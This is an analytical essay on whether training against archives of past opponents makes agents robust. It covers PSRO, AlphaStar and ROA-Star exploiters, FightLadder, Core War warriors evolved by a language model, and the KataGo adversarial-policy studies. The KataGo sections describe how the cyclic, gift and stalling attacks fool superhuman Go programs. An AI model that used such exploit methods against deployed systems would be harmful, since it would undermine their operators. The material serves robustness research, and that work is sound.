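1. Start with a few strategies for each player.
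2. Find an equilibrium of the small game in which only these strategies exist.
3. For each player, search the full set of strategies for a best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, and add it.
4. Repeat until neither search finds an improvement.

Suppose both players start with only rock. The search finds paper. With rock and paper available, the equilibrium is to play paper every time. The next search finds scissors. With all three moves available, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and the algorithm stops because no response does better.

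Now suppose the search can't find scissors. It finds no improvement on paper and stops, apparently at an equilibrium. The resulting player has zero measured exploitability but loses every game to anyone who knows about scissors. More generally,

true exploitability = measured exploitability + (payoff of the best possible attack − payoff of the best attack found)

We can't measure the last term from the search, so the guarantee doesn't apply to an archive built by a weak attacker. The proof requires best responses from the whole strategy set, and the archive contains only the responses the attacker found.

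Nobody can search every strategy in StarCraft, or every way of writing a spam email. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore replaced the exact search with reinforcement learning. Their method, policy-space response oracles, trains a new policy (a complete rule for playing the game) against a mixture of stored policies, adds it to the store, and recalculates the mixture. If the mixture contains only the newest policy, the method amounts to responding to the last move, which is prone to cycling. If it weights all stored policies equally, the method is fictitious play, and if it is an equilibrium of the game restricted to stored policies, the method is double oracle. Fictitious play can handle approximate responses, but a response that misses a whole method of attack can be very far from the best one.

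### Overfitting to training partners

Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much agents overfit to the partners they trained with. They trained several pairs of agents in exactly the same way, except for the random numbers used, and then swapped partners. If D is the average reward of pairs that trained together and O the average reward of pairs that didn't, then

proportional loss = (D − O) / D

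In a game of laser tag on a small map, D was 30.44 and O was 20.03, a loss of 34.2%. On two other maps, where the players could see less, the losses were 62.5% and 71.7%. A faster, approximate version of policy-space response oracles reduced the three losses to 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%. On the last map, five levels of stored policies gave a loss of 15.6%, and ten levels were hardly better. In two other games, which needed little coordination, there was almost no loss even without this method.

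These results support training against a varied store of opponents, but they come from swapping existing partners, much like the cross-tests on robots. Lanctot and colleagues also measured exploitability in a version of poker with a six-card deck, where a computer can calculate exact best responses. Their methods did better against a fixed set of opponents than a version of fictitious play that used neural networks, but they ended up more exploitable, so anyone choosing between the players by their results against known opponents would have chosen the more exploitable one.

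### Better exploiters

AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust, but it could also mean that the exploiters weren't good enough to find the remaining weaknesses.

Good evidence supports the second explanation. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, point out that strong human players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. Vinyals and colleagues give the cannon rush as an example of their validation strategies, so beating one agent that has learned a strategy evidently doesn't guarantee beating a person who uses it well.

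The exploiters also had comparatively little time to train. Huang and colleagues estimate that an AlphaStar main agent trained for about 190 billion steps. A main exploiter trained for at most 4 billion steps, about 2% as many, before it was reset.

Huang and colleagues built a new league, ROA-Star, in which most exploiters get a specific strategy to try. They collected 193 strategies from human games, each described by what a player builds and in what order. Whenever an exploiter resets, it takes one of three forms:

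- With a 50% chance, it starts from the imitation network and learns a strategy that the main agent is bad at carrying out. It gets a reward for each correct item in the building order until its first mistake.
- With a 30% chance, it starts as a copy of the main agent and refines one of the strategies with which the main agent wins most often.
- With a 20% chance, it searches freely, like AlphaStar's exploiters.

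Which attacks the exploiters could learn depended heavily on their rewards. Huang and colleagues tried six uncommon strategies with the kind of reward that AlphaStar used for following a human strategy, and the agents never reached the last item in the build order. With the new rewards, agents that had built every earlier item correctly also built the last one correctly between 50% and 80% of the time.

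Huang and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league and trained it and their own league, ROA-Star, for ten days on the same amount of hardware. They then tested each league's main agent against all the models from both leagues, with 100 games per pairing. The rebuilt AlphaStar agent won 70.2% of its games on average but only 1% against its toughest opponent. ROA-Star's agent won 84.1% on average and 44% against its toughest opponent.

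Part of this improvement comes from ROA-Star's agents also learning to scout and predict what the opponent was building. Separate five-day runs suggest that both this and the changes to the exploiters helped. Giving exploiters random human strategies made the main agent more robust than AlphaStar's, and choosing the strategies as ROA-Star does worked better still.

Three professional players then acted as new attackers. Each played 20 games against the finished agent, ROA-Star, with breaks to watch replays and plan, and a week between the first ten games and the last ten. Two of them chose to be paid more for a win than for a loss. ROA-Star won 10, 12 and 10 of the 20 games. It led all three players at first, but its win rate fell as they learned more about it. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could beat it consistently. That is a fair reading of the 60 games,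 but because the agent's win rate was falling, the players might have found such a strategy with another 20 games each.

Another way to strengthen exploiters is to let them use the main agent's ratings of positions. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) gave an exploiter extra reward for reaching positions that the main agent rated as bad for itself. In Connect 4, this exploiter learned much faster than an ordinary one, even though the ratings came from a search only three moves deep. An exploiter that relied entirely on the ratings, with no reward for winning, failed to learn the game.

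### Training a new exploiter after the league has finished

The clearest test is to freeze the finished agent and give a new exploiter plenty of time to train against it. Researchers have beaten very strong Go programs this way. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trained Street Fighter II agents with several of the methods above and ran this test on them. The two numbers in each table cell are for agents on the left and right of the screen.

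| Training method | Best Elo | New exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents learning against each other, no archive | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| AlphaStar-style league | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The league's left-side agent was rated 600 points above the one trained without an archive, but a new exploiter beat it almost as often as it beat the other agent. On the right side, the league's agent was slightly easier to exploit, though the differences are within the variation between runs. A player at equilibrium would lose no more than half its games. People could also beat the agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and then landing well-timed low kicks.

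Li and colleagues do see some benefit from training against other learners, because an agent trained only against the game's built-in opponent lost to a new exploiter 99% of the time on both sides. Their league was far smaller than AlphaStar's, and the built-in opponent was rated higher than most of the agents they compared. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can gain a large lead in Elo while becoming almost no more robust, but it doesn't show how a league on AlphaStar's scale would have done.

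*FootsiesGym* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared training methods on a simplified fighting game. The agent trained with prioritized fictitious self-play beat all the others on average, but it was not significantly less exploitable than agents trained with versions of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The game has a special attack that random play produces only about 0.001% of the time. Almost none of the agents learned to use it, so an archive of their past versions would contain hardly any examples of it.

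*VGC-Bench* (2025) reports a similar test on competitive Pokémon battles. New exploiters trained for 3 million steps won about 100% of their games against each of the four highest-rated agents. One agent, trained on human games and then through fictitious play, won all five matches against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced one. Strong players could adapt and beat it after enough games in a row.

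*Learning to Contest* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for agents that share a resource and face a selfish free-rider. On its exploitability scale, a group with no protection scores 6. Against a newly trained free-rider, agents trained against one fixed free-rider that always claimed the resource scored between 1.90 and 2.24, while agents trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored between 1.20 and 1.51. The pool did protect against a new attacker, but the baseline was training against a single fixed opponent, which is a much weaker comparison than self-play.

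## Core War programs: evolving against every previous champion

The StarCraft experiments compared training with and without past players, but they didn't vary how many past players an agent faced. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) varied that number in Core War, a programming game from 1984, using players written by a language model.

### The game

In Core War, two or more short programs called warriors share one block of memory, the core, and each wins by making the others crash. Warriors are written in Redcode, a language made for the game. In the version Kumar and colleagues used, the core is a ring of 8,000 cells with one instruction in each. A simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. It doesn't distinguish between code and data, so a warrior can overwrite an opponent's instructions or its own.

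The instruction DAT kills any process that executes it, so a simple attack is to scatter DATs around the core until the opponent executes one. Other warriors copy themselves to many places, or search the core for the opponent before attacking. A warrior can also split into many processes, and it is eliminated only when all of them are dead. If no warrior has been eliminated when time runs out, the round is a draw, according to *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark that uses Core War as one of its arenas.

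Each battle lasts at most 80,000 steps. Kumar and colleagues share N points among N warriors. Each step is worth N / 80,000 points, split equally among the warriors still alive at that step. If one of two warriors dies at step 20,000, each has earned 0.25 points by then. The survivor earns another 1.5, so the final score is 1.75 to 0.25. One warrior defeats another if it has the higher average score over 20 one-on-one battles with random starting positions.

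### A new champion every round

The algorithm starts with one warrior, w₀. In round t it looks for

wₜ = the warrior w with the highest expected score in a core that also contains w₀, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁

The winner joins the list and never changes. Kumar and colleagues present this as a deliberately minimal version of existing self-play methods. It is closely related to fictitious play but doesn't calculate a mixture of opponents. All the opponents are in the core at the same time, and they fight each other as well as the new warrior. A new warrior can therefore score well partly because two of its predecessors destroyed each other, and it may still lose to one of them in a duel.

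Within a round, the search uses an algorithm called MAP-Elites. It sorts candidate warriors into a grid by how many processes they start and how much of the core they use, and keeps only the best one in each cell. At each step it picks a warrior from the grid at random, has the language model alter it, and tests the result. The new version enters the grid if its cell is empty or it outscores the warrior there. Users of MAP-Elites call the grid an archive, but it holds candidates for the current round, not past opponents. The grid preserves odd designs that score badly now but may lead to something better. When Kumar and colleagues reduced it to a single cell, the search found weaker warriors, especially in later rounds.

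The language model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Its instructions included a short Redcode manual, but it received no information about how the battles went.

### Specialists against single opponents

As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues evolved a warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors, using a single round of 1,000 steps each time. Without evolution, a warrior written by the model defeated 1.7% of the human-written ones on average. Selecting the best of eight attempts produced a set that collectively defeated 22.1%. The 294 evolved warriors collectively defeated 89.1%, and defeated or tied with 96.3%, or 283. But a single evolved warrior defeated or tied with only 27.9% on average, or about 82.

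The 96.3% figure is the share of human warriors that at least one evolved warrior can match. This coverage is useful only to someone who knows which opponent is coming and can choose a warrior to suit. An attacker with a fixed target knows this, but a defender usually doesn't. The experiment therefore came close to testing the human warriors against new attackers. The search built an attacker for each finished human program, and nearly nine in ten of those programs lost to at least one warrior in the resulting collection.

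### Histories of one to ten champions

The main experiment had 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior, and compared several history lengths, K. With K = 1, a new warrior faces only the previous champion. With K = 3 it faces the last three, and K = 10 is what the paper calls the full algorithm. (The full runs produced 1,920 grids, or 20 per run. If that means 20 rounds, even K = 10 left out the oldest champions in the second half of a run.)

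After training, each champion fought 317 human-written warriors one at a time. Its generality is the share of them it defeated or tied. Average generality rose over the rounds at every K. Kumar and colleagues show the size of the gain only on a graph, as points and fitted curves. They tested whether generality changed significantly over the rounds, but not whether it rose more at one K than at another.

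The paper gives exact results for one warrior, which defeated 254 of the 317 human-written warriors (80.13%) and defeated or tied with 268 (84.54%). It was chosen from a very large number of champions as an example of good performance, so a typical champion probably did worse.

The paper calls the 317 test warriors unseen but doesn't say whether they include any of the 96 starting warriors. Any overlap would have little direct effect. Each run started from only one human warrior, so even if all 96 were in the test set, only one of the 317 test opponents would have appeared in that run. This could raise the run's generality by at most 0.3 percentage points.

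### Fewer cycles

Kumar and colleagues also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among the champions. The total across all runs was 77% lower at K = 10 than at K = 1.

The longer history caused this, since the two conditions differed in K. In every cycle, an older champion defeats a newer one, and training against a longer history penalises more of these defeats, as with the spam filter trained on both spammers at once.

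About a quarter of the cycles remained. Some may involve champions that were too far apart to have met in training. Others may come from the free-for-all, which doesn't require a new champion to win every duel. The later champions of the K = 10 runs may also have drawn more often, which would reduce the number of cycles without making them better at beating old opponents. The paper doesn't report how many duels were draws.

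### Better scores against unseen warriors

The reason generality rose is much less clear. It rose even at K = 1, where the number of opponents never grew, although Kumar and colleagues conclude that evolving against "a growing history of opponents" produces more robust strategies. The K = 1 runs also had the most cycles, so warriors can cycle against each other and still improve against outsiders. Similarly, past players had helped AlphaStar mainly against its own past versions.

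Another possible cause is that, at every K, each round's search started with all the previous champions in the grid. Even the K = 1 runs therefore had a full archive, which they used as a source of parents instead of opponents. A champion from round 15 could inherit code from all the earlier champions, including tricks that worked against opponents it never faced.

Later champions also came from a longer search than the baseline warriors, which had a single round, because each round continued from the results of the last. A fair comparison would give a run the same total number of steps against one fixed opponent, but Kumar and colleagues report no such run. The baseline was also at a disadvantage because its search didn't start from human programs. The multi-round runs seem to have had a human-written warrior among the parents from the start, since their list of champions begins with w₀.

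To separate these effects, an experiment would have to vary the opponents and the parents independently. If K = 10 still beat K = 1 when neither search inherited any champions, the advantage would come from the longer list of opponents.

### Old human programs as a test

The 317 human warriors make a good held-out test because, unlike the opponents that the Generalist robots were checked against, they had no influence on which candidates survived. Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, a summary by the company where several of the researchers work, makes the same point, saying that the method doesn't need to "train on the test set". GPT-4.1 mini's training data may have included some of these programs, which came from public collections on GitHub, but the model's 1.7% score without evolution suggests that this didn't help it much.

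The human warriors can't adapt, though, and weren't written to beat the evolved ones, so high generality doesn't show how a champion would do against a warrior built to beat it. A fresh-attacker test would only require a new search against the last champion, like the baseline's searches against human warriors. The K = 1 runs already come close to this, because each new champion is evolved to beat the previous one. If champions were becoming harder to exploit, their successors should score less well against them. Kumar and colleagues publish the scores from each round but don't analyse them for this trend.

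Human players have run a tougher test for decades on the game's online "hills", where newcomers challenge the warriors already there and weak ones drop off. *What is Core War?*, a site for players, reports that one warrior joined a hill in January 2006 and survived 2,289 challenges before another pushed it off. Rival players had years to look for a way to beat it. The site also publishes graphs that link each of the top 50 warriors on several hills to the opponent that beats it by the most, so even strong warriors have an opponent that can beat them.

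### More varied champions

Over successive rounds, champions from different runs scored more alike against the 317 human-written warriors, although their code stayed just as varied. Kumar and colleagues compare this to eyes or wings evolving separately in different species. The trend was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. It may mean that there is one good general strategy, but every run also used the same language model, and its biases could have pushed them all in the same direction.

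In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) reused the code to test whether a mixture of models does better. They compared one search with four parallel searches that shared champions, keeping the total number of language model calls about the same. The four searches used either copies of one model or four different models. The table gives the peak share of held-out human warriors that a champion defeated or tied.

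| Model | One search | Four searches, same model | Four searches, mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.0% | 72.5% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.0% | 53.8% | 70.0% |

The mixture came first in all four rows, while four copies of the same model did worse than a single search in two of them. This fits the robot experiments, in which an archive filled by ten separate populations did better than one filled by a single population. But there were few runs, and many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Champions from other models also served both as opponents and as possible parents, so this experiment, like the original, can't separate the effects of those two roles.

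In *Beyond Static Evaluation*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the opponents separately in a simulated game of capture the flag between teams of three boats. Their language models rewrote whole strategy programs, and each new champion joined the pool of opponents. When new champions were not added, the combined score against ten test opponents, five of them unseen, fell from 0.521 to 0.450. This suggests that past champions helped, but the difference comes from a single run of each version and isn't statistically significant (p = 0.084).

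Careful measurement made a bigger difference in the same experiment. Choosing champions from three games per opponent, instead of confirming them with 20, lowered the score to 0.385. Three-game scores barely correlated with results from the longer tests, so an archive chosen that way may consist largely of lucky programs.

### Would it work for cybersecurity?

Kumar and colleagues suggest that methods like theirs could "red-team" systems (attack them to find weaknesses) before release, and that the core ideas could in principle carry over to real-world cybersecurity. The baseline gives some support to the first idea. A small language model that knew little Redcode found an answer to most of the fixed programs, and the second step of the archive loop consists of finding new attackers. However, real software is a far harder target than a program of at most 100 instructions, run in a simulator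 that shows exactly which program crashed.

There is less reason to expect better defences. In Core War both sides do the same job, so each champion can serve as the next one's opponent. A spam filter can't act as a spammer, so its owner would need a second population of attackers, as in the predator and prey experiments. The core also contains no innocent programs, so a warrior can attack everything outside its own code with no equivalent of a false positive to avoid.

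*PRECEPT* (2026), a design for language-model agents, borrows the idea of a growing history to stop an agent from repeating its mistakes, but it overstates the Core War result. It cites the work as showing that agents trained by static optimisation fail 72% of the time "against novel adversarial dynamics". That figure appears to be 100% minus the baseline's 27.9%, which measures how specialists trained on one opponent did against a fixed set of human-written programs that did not adapt to them.

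## Go programs: nine rounds of defence and a new attacker

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a program against past attackers protects it from new ones, which the Core War experiments did not test. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, they took a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, trained it for nine rounds against a series of attackers, and then trained new attackers against it.

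### KataGo and the cyclic attack

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, learned mainly by playing itself. Its neural network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning from any position. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to explore possible continuations, with the amount of exploration measured in "visits". Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's network of December 2023 needs only 64 visits per move to be stronger than the best human player on record.

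In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) had already found that such a program can lose to a very bad player. They trained an attacker against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and then using stronger ones. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick with a fixed rule about passing and ran the attack again.

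The second attacker found the cyclic attack, described on the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The attacker builds a group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones now form a closed loop, which the attacker surrounds in turn. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but keeps rating its position as winning, even many moves after it is too late. A human amateur would capture the inside group first.

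This attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits, yet it loses to amateurs. Human experts have also learned to beat strong Go programs with the same method.

### Attack cost

With enough computing power, anyone could beat KataGo by training a better Go program. A win rate therefore means little unless we know how much training the attacker needed. Tseng and colleagues use this cost as one of their measures of robustness. For a chosen win rate w,

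attack cost = the least computation that can train an attacker to beat the defender in at least a share w of games, with no more search per move than the defender uses

Nobody can try every way of training an attacker, so a successful attack gives only an upper limit on how much training an attacker needs. For w = 50%, the amount of training the defender had is an upper limit even without an experiment, because a copy of the defender wins half its games against the original.

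Tseng and colleagues measure computation in GPU-days. One GPU-day is a day of computing on a V100, an older Nvidia chip. They usually report an attacker's computation as a percentage of the defender's. Unless stated otherwise, the attacker's figure includes the training of any earlier attacker that it started from.

They also propose that a program should not lose through blunders that a competent human would reliably avoid, a standard that doesn't depend on computation. Every program they tested failed it by losing to attacks that an amateur could stop almost every time.

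### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's developer began defending against the cyclic attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-made positions that resembled it. Online players kept finding other versions, so he added more positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games. The December 2023 network never lost to it.

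Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the attacker by continuing its training against the newly defended network. They report in their introduction that this raised its win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence, but they don't give the number of visits for that figure. In their detailed results, the fine-tuned attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, and its training used 13% as much computation in total as the defender's. It still used a cyclic attack, but the shape inside the loop was almost the same every time. The researchers suspect that the defence had narrowed the range of attacks that work.

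Another attacker was trained from an early version of the original, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack. This "gift" attacker took 6% as much compute to train as the defender and won 91% of games at 512 visits with a completely different trick. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then has to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life.

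KataGo's developer explains this blind spot in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about the research. Similar shapes are fairly common in real games and usually harmless, and the network's predictions for these positions don't change when the repetition rule changes. The trap is only two or three moves deep, so KataGo usually finds it with more search, and the gift attacker's win rate drops sharply as visits increase.

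In February 2024, the developer added positions from both new attackers to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the fine-tuned cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits fell from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues responded with another attacker, which made a bigger, longer loop. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

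The extra defence did not obviously increase the compute needed for the next attack. Fine-tuning this last attacker took 293 GPU-days, compared with 1,098 for the previous cyclic one. Tseng and colleagues don't think the newer network was easier to exploit. They guess that the earlier attacker trained inefficiently and got stuck on a narrow version of the attack. Compute estimates based on one or two training runs are evidently rough. The new attack was also easy for a person to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, used it by hand to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

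### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The second defence, iterated adversarial training, is close to the archive loop and doesn't need anyone to construct positions by hand. It began with the undefended KataGo network of June 2022 and the original cyclic attacker. Each of the nine rounds had two steps:

1. The defender plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate against the attacker stops rising.
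2. The attacker trains against a frozen copy of the new defender, until it wins most games at a target number of visits or has used up its computing budget.

The self-play games are included to preserve ordinary performance, like the legitimate mail in a spam filter's training data. In a preliminary experiment, the network often became much weaker at normal Go when self-play supplied 80% or less of the training data. Tseng and colleagues settled on about 90%, which corresponds to 82% of games because the defender learns from both sides' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the attacker.

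The defender never plays the older attackers again, but it does have an archive of old games to train on. KataGo's training program draws its data from a large window of recent games, and here the window included all the games from earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned this, but they think it helps explain why defenders still beat the older attackers.

The defence worked well against the attackers it had trained on. Each defender soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest attacker at 256 visits, and with at least 16 visits it could usually beat all the earlier attackers too. Its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the attackers played terrible Go. Every defender remained easy to beat when it used very little search.

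Learning to stop an attack took far less compute than finding the next one. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, or 18 times as much. In the fourth round, training the defender took 8 GPU-days and training the attacker took 1,195.

The defence also weakened the program in ordinary games. At 4,096 visits, the final defender was rated 107 Elo points below the original network and lost to it in 66% of games. Both were still far stronger than any human, but for a spam filter the equivalent loss might be a higher false positive rate.

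### New attackers against the final defender

Tseng and colleagues tested the final defender with three attackers trained specifically against it. One was the ninth attacker in the series, which no defender had trained against. It had the advantage of having developed alongside the defenders for eight rounds.

The other two attackers had no access to the earlier defenders. The "atari" attacker started from the same early version of the original attacker as the gift attacker. It is named for leaving many of its own stones in atari, where the opponent can capture them on the next move. The "stalling" attacker started from the finished cyclic attacker and passes on its first few moves. Both again learned cyclic attacks.

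The table compares these attackers with one that the defender had trained on and one that had trained only against KataGo's own networks.

| Attacker | Type of test | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eighth in the series | Archive | 300 | about 3% |
| Fine-tuned against KataGo's 2023 networks | Held-out | 256 (implied) | 5% |
| Atari | Fresh | 512 | 81% |
| Atari | Fresh | 4,096 | 4% |
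| Stalling | Fresh | 512 | 91% |
| Stalling | Fresh | 4,096 | 5% |
| Ninth in the series | Fresh | 4,096 | 59% |
| Ninth in the series | Fresh | 65,536 | 42% |

Anyone who ran only the first two tests would have concluded that the defence had worked. The held-out attacker even used the same general method as the fresh ones. The defender's results against the held-out attacker improved steadily over the first four rounds, so the training did carry over to some attacks outside the archive. But those results then stopped improving, and the final defender still lost most of its games at 512 visits to attackers trained against it. The extra visits should have helped the defender, so the gap between the tests is probably larger than the table suggests.

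The new attackers' slightly larger search, 600 visits to the defender's 512, doesn't explain their success. When Tseng and colleagues cut the gift, atari and stalling attackers to 64 visits, each still won between 55% and 91% of its games against a defender with 512.

The defence did make attacks less successful when the defender searched more. The original attacker had quickly learned to beat the undefended network at high visits, but the atari attacker stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days, with a win rate of 4% at 4,096 visits. There was no such gain at low visits. After 500 GPU-days, the atari attacker was winning more than 60% of its games at 256 visits, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the undefended network.

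The ninth attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so the 4% figure doesn't mean that the final defender is safe at high visits. More training might have helped the atari attacker. The original attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits. Tseng and colleagues say they can't predict from the atari attacker's progress whether the same would happen with it.

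They put the atari attacker's compute at under 5% of the final defender's. That comparison is a little unfair to the defence, because 21,681 of the defender's 28,296 GPU-days went on KataGo's normal training before the nine rounds began. The atari attacker's 1,401 GPU-days are 21% of the remaining 6,615, which covered the defence and all the attackers it used. The ninth attacker, which worked at high visits, took 7,337 GPU-days, slightly more than the whole defence, but most of that went on earlier attackers that are also counted in the defence's total.

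### Many versions of one attack

All nine attackers in the series used a cyclic attack, but they varied the size and position of the loop and the shape of the group inside it. The second attacker built a very large inside group, while the ninth tended to build a tiny diamond. A human player who can stop one version can almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo's network had to learn to stop each one more or less separately.

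KataGo's developer thinks this happens because the number of possible cyclic positions is enormous. The loop can be large or small, the group inside it can be safe or doomed, and either may be in a race to capture other stones. Such positions are rare in self-play, so the network has little chance to learn them. Once an attacker finds one or two of the resulting flaws, nothing in its training pushes it to find others. Each attacker in the series also started from the previous one, so the archive had little variety, like the single-lineage archives in the robot experiments.

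The weakness doesn't seem to come from the type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which works out the state of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suspected this was the problem. As a third defence, Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It learned only from self-play and reached the level of a top professional. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a fine-tuned version won 78% at 65,536 visits. The weakness appeared early in training and persisted as the program got stronger.

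Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play itself is at fault, because playing only opponents just like itself does little to make a program explore unusual positions. They also mention a network by Wu and colleagues (2024) that combines the two designs. It handled a set of cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but was still vulnerable.

The researchers conclude that any fixed attack is easy to defend against, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The bottleneck is finding the attacks, so they suggest looking for faster ways to do that. They also suggest methods such as policy-space response oracles, which might find and remove these weaknesses during training, and defences that keep changing while the attacker is learning.

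The first few rounds helped against a held-out attack, which gives some support for using a larger collection. But the results did not improve after the fourth round, so more attackers from the same series would probably add little. A set of attackers with different starting points and methods looks more promising, though the gift attack shows that it would have to include more than loops.

None of the programs in these experiments withstood new attackers, but the newest program dates from May 2024. KataGo's developer began releasing larger and stronger networks that month, and Tseng and colleagues didn't test those.

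### Training against a population

One way to get more variety is to train against many opponents at once. Czempin and Gleave (2022) tested this on two small games in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. They were responding to earlier experiments on simulated robots, in which training against one attacker stopped that attacker but not a new one.

The defender plays against a population of n opponents that differ only in their random starting values. Training alternates between the defender and its opponents, so the opponents keep adapting. The method keeps no archive of past opponents. Each agent gets the same amount of training, so the total amount of training is n + 1 times that of the defender alone.

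Czempin and Gleave then trained five defenders with each method, froze them, and trained three new attackers against each one. The first game was a version of the laser tag that Lanctot and colleagues had used. After 25 million steps of self-play, a defender lost on average to a new attacker that had trained for fewer than 15 million steps. Attackers needed almost twice as many steps to beat a defender trained with a population of 80. Populations of 20, 40 and 60 generally gave results in between, and the gains shrank as the populations grew.

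This defence took 2,025 million training steps, 25 million each for one agent and 80 opponents, while the attacker needed just under 30 million. The attacker's training nearly doubled in absolute terms but fell from about 60% of the defender's total to about 1.5%. The absolute figure matters more to an attacker, who has to do that training however much the defender did. Still, 81 times the training is a lot for a defender to do just to nearly double the attacker's. Attackers that continued training also eventually beat the population-trained defenders on average. Their average results against the self-play defenders got worse with longer training, which may only mean that training against those defenders was less stable.

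In the second game, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out from how the first player moves. New attackers could exploit defenders trained by self-play only after Czempin and Gleave let the players exchange 50 meaningless signals, which a perfect player would ignore. Population training made the second player significantly more robust, and an attacker had to train for at least as many steps as the defender had to exploit it, but training against two opponents worked as well as training against 16.

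Czempin and Gleave think the difference may depend on how many broad strategies a game allows, since the second game has only a handful. If so, a defender might need only a few opponents even in a complicated game. The Go results make this idea harder to apply, because people see the cyclic attack as one strategy while KataGo's network has to learn its variants separately. The number of opponents a defender needs may therefore also depend on how well its network generalises.

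Czempin and Gleave consider the extra computation acceptable in many cases. Defenders often have more computing power than attackers and can limit how often anyone queries the finished system. An attacker who needs millions of practice games would then take much longer to train, even if the system's weaknesses remained.

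## Spam filters: retraining on old spam and on simulated spammers

Tseng and colleagues had to train every attacker they used against KataGo, which took most of their computing budget. A spam filter's owner can collect real attacks instead, because new spam arrives every day and users report what gets through. These reports accumulate into an archive of past attacks. Some archives are public. Bruce Guenter, for example, has collected spam since early 1998 at "honeypot" addresses, which exist only to attract it, and publishes a new batch every month.

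Spammers also react to filters. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues warn in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that a classifier's performance can fall rapidly after release as the adversary learns to defeat it. In *"In vivo" Spam Filtering* (2003), Fawcett lists other difficulties of filtering a live email account: the mixture of spam and legitimate mail keeps changing, the two kinds of error do different and uncertain amounts of harm, and what counts as spam drifts over time.

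### The game between filter and spammer

Dalvi and colleagues treat filtering as a game in which the filter's owner chooses a rule for sorting mail and the spammer chooses how to alter her messages in response. Alterations cost her something. If she misspells her product's name, for example, fewer people will buy it. She therefore looks for the cheapest change that gets the message through, and gives up if even that costs more than the message is worth.

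The table gives invented payoffs for one email.

| What happens | Owner's payoff | Spammer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks spam | 0 | minus the cost of her changes |
| The filter lets spam through | −1 | 5 minus the cost of her changes |
| The filter blocks legitimate mail | −10 | 0 |
| The filter lets legitimate mail through | 0 | 0 |

If each change costs 1, the spammer will make up to four changes to get a message through, because a fifth would use up her profit.

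These payoffs are not zero-sum, so the convergence proofs behind the StarCraft league don't apply. The owner loses 10 when the filter blocks a legitimate email, but the spammer gains nothing. The spammer's work on disguises also lowers her payoff without raising the owner's. So the owner can't choose a filter just by minimizing the spammer's payoff. Suppose a stricter cut-off would stop five more spam emails a day but block one more legitimate email. The spammer would lose 25, not counting her work on disguises. But the owner would gain 5 and lose 10, so he should keep the old cut-off.

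A spammer does not try to do as much damage as she can. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) consider it overly conservative to assume that she does, because the filter's owner then prepares for attacks that would not be worth the spammer's effort.

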